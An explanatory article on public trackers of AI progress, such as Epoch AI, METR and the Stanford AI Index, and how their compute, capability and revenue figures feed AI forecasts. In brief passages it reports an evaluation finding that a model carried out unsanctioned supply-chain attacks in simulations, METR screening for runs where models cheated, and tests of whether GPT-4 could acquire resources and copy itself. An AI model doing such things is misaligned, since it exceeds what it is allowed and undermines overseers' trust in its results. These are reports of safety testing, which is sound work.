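# Public trackers of AI progress and their use in forecasting transformative AI

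## What AI progress trackers are and who runs them

An AI progress tracker is a project that repeatedly publishes comparable figures on artificial intelligence, as a dashboard, a dataset or a regular report. The figures cover the computing power that goes into AI models, what the models can do, what they cost and how many people use them. Researchers, officials, investors and journalists consult trackers to see how fast AI is advancing. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI might do the work of human experts.

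Ajeya Cotra, one of those forecasters, published her predictions for the end of 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence on 14 January that year. For software work, she began with a chart kept by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart shows each model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and on that trend the best model would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so she forecast 24 hours. She extended two other published series in the same way. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many tests, to rise from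 154 to 169, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from $30.5 billion to $110 billion.

Cotra's 24-hour forecast was soon out of date. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by December. She also returned to a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within the year, which other forecasters had told her was a bit high. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Unless METR adds longer tasks, the chart can't be used to check either of the forecasts it prompted.

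The time horizon, the index score and the revenue total are indicators, quantities that people treat as signs of how AI is progressing. Cotra's 10% is a timeline forecast, an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. Such a forecast means little unless its author defines that level. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A METR report influenced their forecast more than anything else did.

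Most indicators describe frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached at a given date, but definitions vary. In *AI Models*, a database of more than 3,500 models, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten at its release by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A very capable model could therefore fall outside Epoch AI's definition if its developer trained it with relatively little compute.

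### The chain of indicators

The indicators form a loop. Money buys chips, which developers use to train and run models. More capable models attract users, whose payments, along with investors' money, pay for more chips.

Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130% more than the year before, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while, because developers put more of their chips into one training run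 and let it run for longer. This can't continue forever, since a run can only use chips that somebody has bought.

Capability, use and revenue come later in the chain. Lynch writes that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, has tried to relate capability to revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it found that the leading developer's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

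Spending commitments, building permits and construction tend to come first. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so its construction gives observers some idea of future computing power. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site today. Capability gains come later, once the chips are running and a training run has finished. Use and revenue come last, though the lag can be short. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

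Early indicators such as chip purchases give longer warning but weaker evidence, because they don't determine how capable the resulting models will be. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. Nobody could have predicted this from chip sales, whose growth had slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Revenue, a late indicator, is hard to interpret because it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, as well as on whether models are useful enough to pay for.

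### The main trackers

Epoch AI comes closest to covering the whole chain, from chips and data centres to models, companies and public opinion. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of models, and added the other datasets later. METR concentrates on what models can do unaided. Cotra took her starting figure from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. In the May update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly report, is updated much less often but covers much more, from technical performance to public attitudes.

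Artificial Analysis and Arena are companies that rank AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that averages nine sets of tests, which the company runs itself under identical conditions. The company also measures how quickly models respond and repeats those tests every six hours, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Arena ranks models using votes from the public. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which model wrote it. Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. This method assigns each AI model a strength $s$ and puts the probability that model A beats model B at $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$, so a model of strength 3 should win three votes in four against a model of strength 1. The votes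 measure which answers people prefer, and people may prefer an incorrect answer.

The British government runs a tracker too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduced the institute's first public overview of trends, based on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry. The institute also publishes individual results between reports. In September 2026, for example, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Some AI developers publish usage reports, which give statistics on how people use their products, based on records that outsiders cannot see.

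| Tracker | Who runs it | What it tracks | How often it updates | Where its raw data come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Research nonprofit | Training compute, chips, data centres, company finances, test scores | New models almost daily; other datasets vary | Publications, satellite images, permits, press reports, its own tests |
| METR | Research nonprofit | Time horizons of AI models, mainly on software tasks | Irregularly | Its own test runs; completion times of paid human experts |
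| Stanford AI Index (Lynch) | Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, with a steering committee from universities and industry | Research, capabilities, investment, adoption, public opinion | Yearly since 2017 | Mostly existing datasets, tests and surveys |
| Artificial Analysis | Company with private investors | Test scores, speed and cost of over 500 models | Speed every six hours; scores as it tests new models | Its own tests |
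| Arena | Company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses | Which models' answers people prefer | As votes come in | Votes by visitors to its website |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Security-relevant abilities, autonomy, safeguards | First trends report in December 2025; single results in between | Its own tests since November 2023 |
| Developers' usage reports | The AI developers themselves | Who uses their products, and for what | No common schedule | The companies' own usage records |

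The trackers overlap. Epoch AI counts the Stanford AI Index among its partners and notes that the Index cites Epoch's research. When the two report the same number, it may come from the same dataset.

### How to read the numbers

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 16,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need 58 days.

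A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, has 66 tasks for a model to carry out on a computer's command line, so a model that passes 33 of them scores 50%. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. If two models get 98 and 99 out of 100, they differ by one question, which could be due to luck.

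Trackers express the same growth in several ways. A quantity that grows by a factor $g$ each year has a doubling time of $12 \times \ln 2 / \ln g$ months. The doubling time is nine months for chip sales, which grow 2.5-fold a year, and just over five months for training compute, which grows fivefold. Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, which makes a trend easy to extend. On the same axis, a step from 12 to 24 hours looks no bigger than a step from one hour to two.

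A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. Planned Obsolescence gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a difference of between three and four doublings. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, the interval would span more than a year of progress.

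### Measured, estimated and company-reported figures

Some published figures are measurements, made by running tests or counting votes. METR runs a model six times on each task, for a total of about a thousand runs, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Measurements still depend on choices and can contain mistakes. METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting an error in its analysis, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recounts. Measurements can also rely partly on estimates. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and times them, but for some tasks it has only an expert's guess at the duration. Cotra points out that these guesses are more common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

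Other figures are estimates from indirect evidence. No public register lists the chips in a data centre, so Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. It estimates 15.1 gigawatts of power for the computers at 96 sites. Its estimates for a single site can vary considerably. Epoch AI's data-centre page gives Colossus 2, in Memphis, the capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips, while its trends page gives 1.5 million. Training compute is often less certain. Epoch AI takes it from developers' publications when possible and otherwise infers it, for example from the hardware and the length of the training run. It labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively, in either direction. A factor of 30 equals about two years of growth at the current rate. An error that large matters a lot when judging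 whether one model is ahead of another, but has little effect on a trend line through many models if the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel.

Figures for revenue, users and staff mostly come from the companies themselves, through official statements or insiders who talk to journalists. Epoch AI, which also collects these figures, cautions that no single one is completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk and their accounting practices differ. Cotra met this problem when she scored her forecasts for 2025. She had expected annualised AI revenue of about $17 billion that December, but Sage, the forecasting group whose survey she had answered, put it at $30.5 billion. Sage's starting figure was $4.5 billion, so revenue appeared to have grown nearly sevenfold in a year. A friend who looked into it thought the true starting figure was nearer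 $6.4 billion, which would reduce the growth to a little under fivefold and suggests that much of her apparent error may have come from the baseline.

Quantities can also change category. Training compute, for example, is company-reported when a developer publishes it, but outsiders have to estimate it once the developer stops. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much large AI companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and Lynch writes that the most capable models often come with the least information.

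## How AI progress tracking developed from 2016, and the Stanford AI Index

None of the trackers in the table above existed before 2017. Until then, people who wanted to know how fast AI was advancing relied on expert opinion or on lists for a single field, such as the Swedish Computer Chess Association's records of chess programs.

### Expert panels and hand-kept lists

In 2014 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and his wife Mary endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. A new panel of experts is to assess AI and its effects on society about every five years for at least a century. Grosz and Stone recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the organisers expected to have several years to prepare, but shortened the schedule because AI was entering daily life so quickly.

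In September 2016 the first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), which covered eight areas of life in North American cities, including transport and healthcare, over the previous 15 years and the next 15. The panel thought self-driving transport might soon be common and that AI would replace tasks more often than whole jobs. It left out military uses and concentrated on specialised systems. Grosz and Stone wrote two years later that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

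These were considered judgements, but they included no number that could be updated the following year. In November 2026, the third panel reported its answers to 12 standing questions and compared them with the previous panel's. According to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), the panel concluded that few people had foreseen the current state of AI even five years earlier, and that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

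In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, launched a project to collect measurements of AI progress, explaining that no single place listed the best results on well-defined tests. It wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political or safety questions. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) sorted results by problem (such as recognising images), metric (a particular test) and measurement (one system's score on one date). They merged existing lists, copied missing results out of papers and invited researchers to add more. One entry, marked unsolved, was a single system able to solve every other solved problem on the list.

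The project was active only during 2017. EFF gives no reason for stopping, but keeping the data up to date clearly took a lot of work. Contributors typed in much of it, and even for the program that read Atari scores, someone first had to paste in tables from papers.

AI100's organisers also wanted figures more often than every five years. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist who thought that people discussing AI were "flying blind", devised the AI Index, which first appeared in November 2017. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), it tracked at least 18 measures, including papers, course enrolments, job openings and scores on technical tests. Shoham acknowledged that the Index was very US-centric and that its investment figures covered only venture capital. But it had a project manager from the start and more than a dozen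 data suppliers, including EFF, so it could continue when EFF's project ended.

### "AI and Compute", a famous trend that others revised

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) introduced one of the best-known trends in the field. It tracked training compute on the grounds that compute is easy to quantify, unlike new ideas and data. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have produced sevenfold growth. The original version gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

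Where a paper described a model in enough detail, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications for each training example and multiplied the total by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the maximum. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the first method gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the second gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

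OpenAI aimed for compute estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters next to 300,000-fold growth. The choice of models mattered more, since the trend rested on 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. Less than two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

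Growth in the compute used by the largest models slowed after 2017. Alex Lyzhov, who added seven newer models to OpenAI's data, found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown roughly 500-fold over the same period.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, some companies also trained models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. Compute for these large models seemed to double only about every ten months.

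| Analysis | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

OpenAI's chart had a steep trend line because it started with ordinary models and ended with some of the new, very large ones. The calculation was correct, and the larger dataset gives a similar doubling time of 3.7 months over nearly the same years. But this growth reflected a one-off jump in spending, so it shouldn't be read as a lasting rate.

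This explanation is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and wrote that they were not confident in separating these models from the rest. The data could also fit a single trend that slowed after 2017. Either way, the 3.4-month doubling time was a poor guide to growth in the following years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which researchers at Epoch AI co-wrote, puts growth since 2010 at 4.1-fold a year, a doubling time of about six months. That agrees with the 2022 result, but the two are not really independent, because Epoch AI's database grew out of the same data collection effort.

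The revision greatly changes extrapolations. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold, while one that doubles every 5.7 months grows about 1,500-fold. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser were still using OpenAI's figure to project the cost of training.

### Why the public leaderboards closed

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018. The website linked research papers to their code and ranked the results for each combination of task, dataset and metric, much as EFF had done. Anyone could contribute. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, Facebook bought the site in December 2019 and ran it until 24 July 2025. The volunteers who added results couldn't keep the site running after Facebook gave it up.

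The next day Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a replacement in partnership with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) records that the old address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers and that the leaderboards are gone. Codesota has an interest in the matter because it offers its own site as a successor. Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, has since been trying to revive Papers with Code. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the rankings, which removes most of the typing, but he checks the results himself, so the upkeep again depends on one person.

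Even well-maintained trackers lack the results and details that developers never publish. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index, attributes 87 of the notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. For 80 out of 95 models, the developers did not release the training code. OpenAI, whose 2018 analysis relied on other people's disclosures, is among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about some of their largest models.

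Gaps like these can distort a chart. The highest reported counts of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, have stayed near a trillion for three years. But the leading developers have stopped reporting their counts, and Stanford HAI warns that the flat line probably understates the real growth.

Hugging Face opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and avoided this dependence by running the tests on its own computers, for any openly available model that someone submitted. By mid-2024 the tests were saturated, with the best models scoring so close together that Hugging Face replaced all six tests with harder ones. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025 because the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and the team feared that developers would chase higher scores in directions that no longer mattered.

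### Epoch AI and METR

Sevilla and several of his co-authors founded Epoch AI in 2022 to continue the work behind their paper. They had been collecting data from half a dozen universities and institutes, and had added material from three smaller trackers. A permanent organisation could pay people to maintain the database. It could also estimate what developers didn't publish, so their growing secrecy affected it less than it would a list of published results.

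METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led from 2022 at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Early in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the team tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. It became independent later that year and took the name METR. In 2025 it began publishing its time horizon chart, which tracks AI progress. METR runs its own tests, so it needs access to a model but doesn't need the developer to publish a score. Saturation still affects the chart, as the May 2026 notice about measurements above 16 hours shows.

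### How the AI Index works in 2026

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), published on 13 April, is the ninth edition of the Index. Early editions came out near the end of the year, and *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) is dated December. The Index now comes out in spring, and the change left no edition for 2020.

Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International chair an 18-member steering committee. Shoham, Perrault, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, were on the first committee in 2017 and are still members. A small staff under Sha Sajadieh compiles the report. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion.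 Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time.

Most of the AI Index's numbers come from other organisations. Epoch AI supplies data on models and chips, and Cloudscene supplies a count of the world's data centres. Other suppliers include the programming platform GitHub, the professional network LinkedIn, the labour-market firm Lightcast and the consultancy McKinsey. Each chart has a source line, and Stanford HAI lets readers download the public data behind the charts, so they can often see who produced a figure.

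### Following one chart to its sources

The 2026 edition charts the world's AI computing capacity, which reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The source line names Epoch AI, and the data almost certainly come from its AI Chip Sales explorer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes that tool as a way to track how much AI computing power exists. Epoch AI has no complete count of chips, so it infers the numbers from revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. A footnote in the Index explains this and cautions that the estimates show broad trends rather than exact counts.

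According to the same footnote, the data for Nvidia and Google begin in 2022, while those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. Some of the jump from 1.57 million units at the end of 2023 to 2.50 million a quarter later may therefore come from wider coverage. The last bar also looks doubtful, because capacity rose by only 3% in the final quarter of 2025, from 16.5 to 17.1 million, after rising by at least 30% in every earlier quarter. Most likely, some of the sales data for that quarter weren't available yet, in which case the headline figure is too low.

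Any such error also affects the Index's estimate that AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts. Stanford HAI starts with the rated power of the chips sold, 11.8 gigawatts, and multiplies it by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. More than half of the total therefore comes from an assumed ratio. In her summary for the public, Lynch compares the total with New York state's peak demand but doesn't mention the multiplier.

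Copying also introduces simpler mistakes. According to the separately published research chapter, the water that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses in a year could meet the drinking needs of 12 million people, but the full report gives 1.2 million. The share of people in the United Arab Emirates who use generative AI is 64% in the full report and 54% in Lynch's summary. It is safer to check a number from the Index with the supplier named in the source line before relying on it.

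### What a yearly compilation is good for

The Index is most useful for things that change slowly or that no other tracker brings together, such as patents, laws, university courses and public attitudes. For example, China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The 2024 figure was more than a year old when the Index published it, but it's still informative because citations take time to accumulate.

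Fast-moving indicators go out of date between the Index's annual editions. Its data on AI models come from a copy of Epoch AI's database made on 12 February 2026, so they were two months old on publication and will be 14 months old if the next edition appears in April 2027. The capacity chart stops even earlier, at the end of 2025. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the true total by April 2027 will be between four and five times the one on the chart. Test scores can go out of date even faster, and a benchmark that is informative in one edition can be saturated by the next. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year.

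Old editions of the AI Index aren't a reliable record of change, because Epoch AI keeps adding past models to its database. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly counts may not match those in the previous report. It also reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but its chart of how developers release their models shows a fall from 98 to 95, which four late additions for 2025 would turn into an increase.

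## Estimating training compute as developers publish less

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the central quantity in Epoch AI's model database. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the figure covers both pre-training (the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text) and the training of any earlier model the developer built on. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a trained model, in a separate column.

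A company's total compute is much larger, because developers also run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

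Training compute also excludes inference, or running the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final training runs still took a tenth of research compute, they used about a twentieth of the company's total.

### Two calculations for one model

Like OpenAI in 2018, Epoch AI counts the operations where it can. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore

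$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, with repeated text counted each time. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for these $N$ includes only the active ones.

Meta published both inputs to the formula for its Llama 3.1 405B model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it may well have used the same formula, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

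A better check comes from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is usually 30–50% in large training runs, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Meta reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the model, or about 78 days on 16,384 chips. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43%, which reduces the total to 4.2–4.7 × 10²⁵, 10–25% more than the operation count.

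Part of the gap arises because the factor of six leaves out some of the operations in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for one training sequence of this model, which is about 6.5 per parameter per token for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the length in NVIDIA's example. Interruptions may explain some of the rest, since the chip-hours could include time when training had stopped. Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

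| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA's count per sequence × number of sequences | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at Meta's measured utilisation (38–43%) | 4.2–4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at typical utilisation (30–50%) | 3.3–5.5 × 10²⁵ |

All of these results fall well within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" record. The hardware method can be further off when the developer doesn't name the number format. NVIDIA rates the same chip at twice the speed for 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess doubles or halves the estimate.

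### When the developer publishes nothing

Both formulas need facts that only the developer knows for certain. Without them, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then looks up the score of the model in question on each curve to find how much compute a typical model would need to match it. Epoch AI checks these estimates by leaving out some of the scores, and combines the estimates with any evidence about the developer's chips. According to its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI used this combination to estimate 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

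This method can't distinguish better training techniques from more compute. A developer that found a way to get the same score with half the operations would appear to have used twice as many as it did. To limit the problem, Epoch AI compared leading models from 2024 only with models that were roughly as efficient as Llama 3 or better. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

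Epoch AI estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels "Speculative", so the 90% confidence interval spans a factor of 31 in either direction, from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The low end is less than 2% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the high end is more than was used for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Because the label is a broad category, the true uncertainty about GPT-4 may be smaller.

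Some errors affect many models at once, so they don't cancel out in a trend line. If Epoch AI assumes too high a utilisation rate for a whole generation of chips, every hardware estimate from that period is too high. Denain and Wu allowed for this by applying the same utilisation assumption to all the models in each of 50,000 simulations, because they thought utilisation depended mostly on the period rather than on the model.

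### Which models make the trend line

Epoch AI marks some of the models in its database as "notable". According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations (the database's main page still gives the threshold as 1,000)
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
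- the best performance to date on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The cost criterion builds some growth into the data. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, so a new model now has to cost about $5 million to qualify on cost. When a model comes in several sizes, the database also tends to include the one that used the most compute. Cheap models can still qualify through citations, users or performance, but a trend line fitted to all notable models partly reflects these rules.

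Epoch AI bases its headline growth rate of fivefold a year on the top five language models by compute, a narrower group than the top ten that count as "frontier" in the database. Their training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The 90% confidence interval for the yearly rate is fourfold to sixfold, which compounds over five years to growth of between about 1,000-fold and nearly 8,000-fold.

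The trend is much slower when models are chosen by performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant a 56-fold increase. Both trends can be correct, because the models with the most compute often weren't the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals. The fivefold rate describes growth in the largest training runs, and forecasters shouldn't assume that the compute used to train the best models is growing as fast.

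The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and another year of fivefold growth would have led to a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Epoch AI knows of no such run, either nobody has done one or the developer hasn't revealed enough to estimate its compute.

### Does training compute still track capability?

Training compute predicts benchmark performance among models built in the same way. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models with up to 10²² FLOP each. It used these and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the biggest of the small ones.

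The relationship is much weaker between models trained in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Until about September 2024, most language models had used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Developers then learned to improve models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

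Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with older methods. The tenfold figure is rough, since it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. But even a much smaller saving would make the benchmark method overestimate training compute. Curves fitted to older models would probably have assigned GPT-5 more compute than GPT-4.5, when it actually used less.

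In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this break in the trend to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up much of the total, and developers could then increase it only by making their whole training runs larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but unless OpenAI publishes how much compute it used, outsiders can check the prediction only against another uncertain estimate.

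Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to estimate. The model writes out attempts and then learns from them, so an outsider needs to know both how much text it generated and how much it learned from. Chips are less efficient at this work. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, and either range leaves far more room for error than the 38–43% that Meta measured. It is also unclear what to include. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the large one.

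Training compute doesn't include the reasoning a model does when it is used. A model that reasons for longer can get a better score with no further training, using about two operations per parameter for every token it generates. Companies have to divide their chips between pre-training, post-training and inference, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University explained in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Lohn thought that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with Grok 4, which had more pre-training data than any other model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Training compute is still a good measure of how much a developer put into one model, but it is a weaker sign of capability than it was before 2024. It indicates capability most reliably when comparing models from the same developer and period.

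### The fall in disclosure

Outsiders need these estimates more often now because developers publish less. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders cannot count the training operations without the parameter count and dataset size, and if they estimate compute from hardware instead, they have to guess the duration as well.

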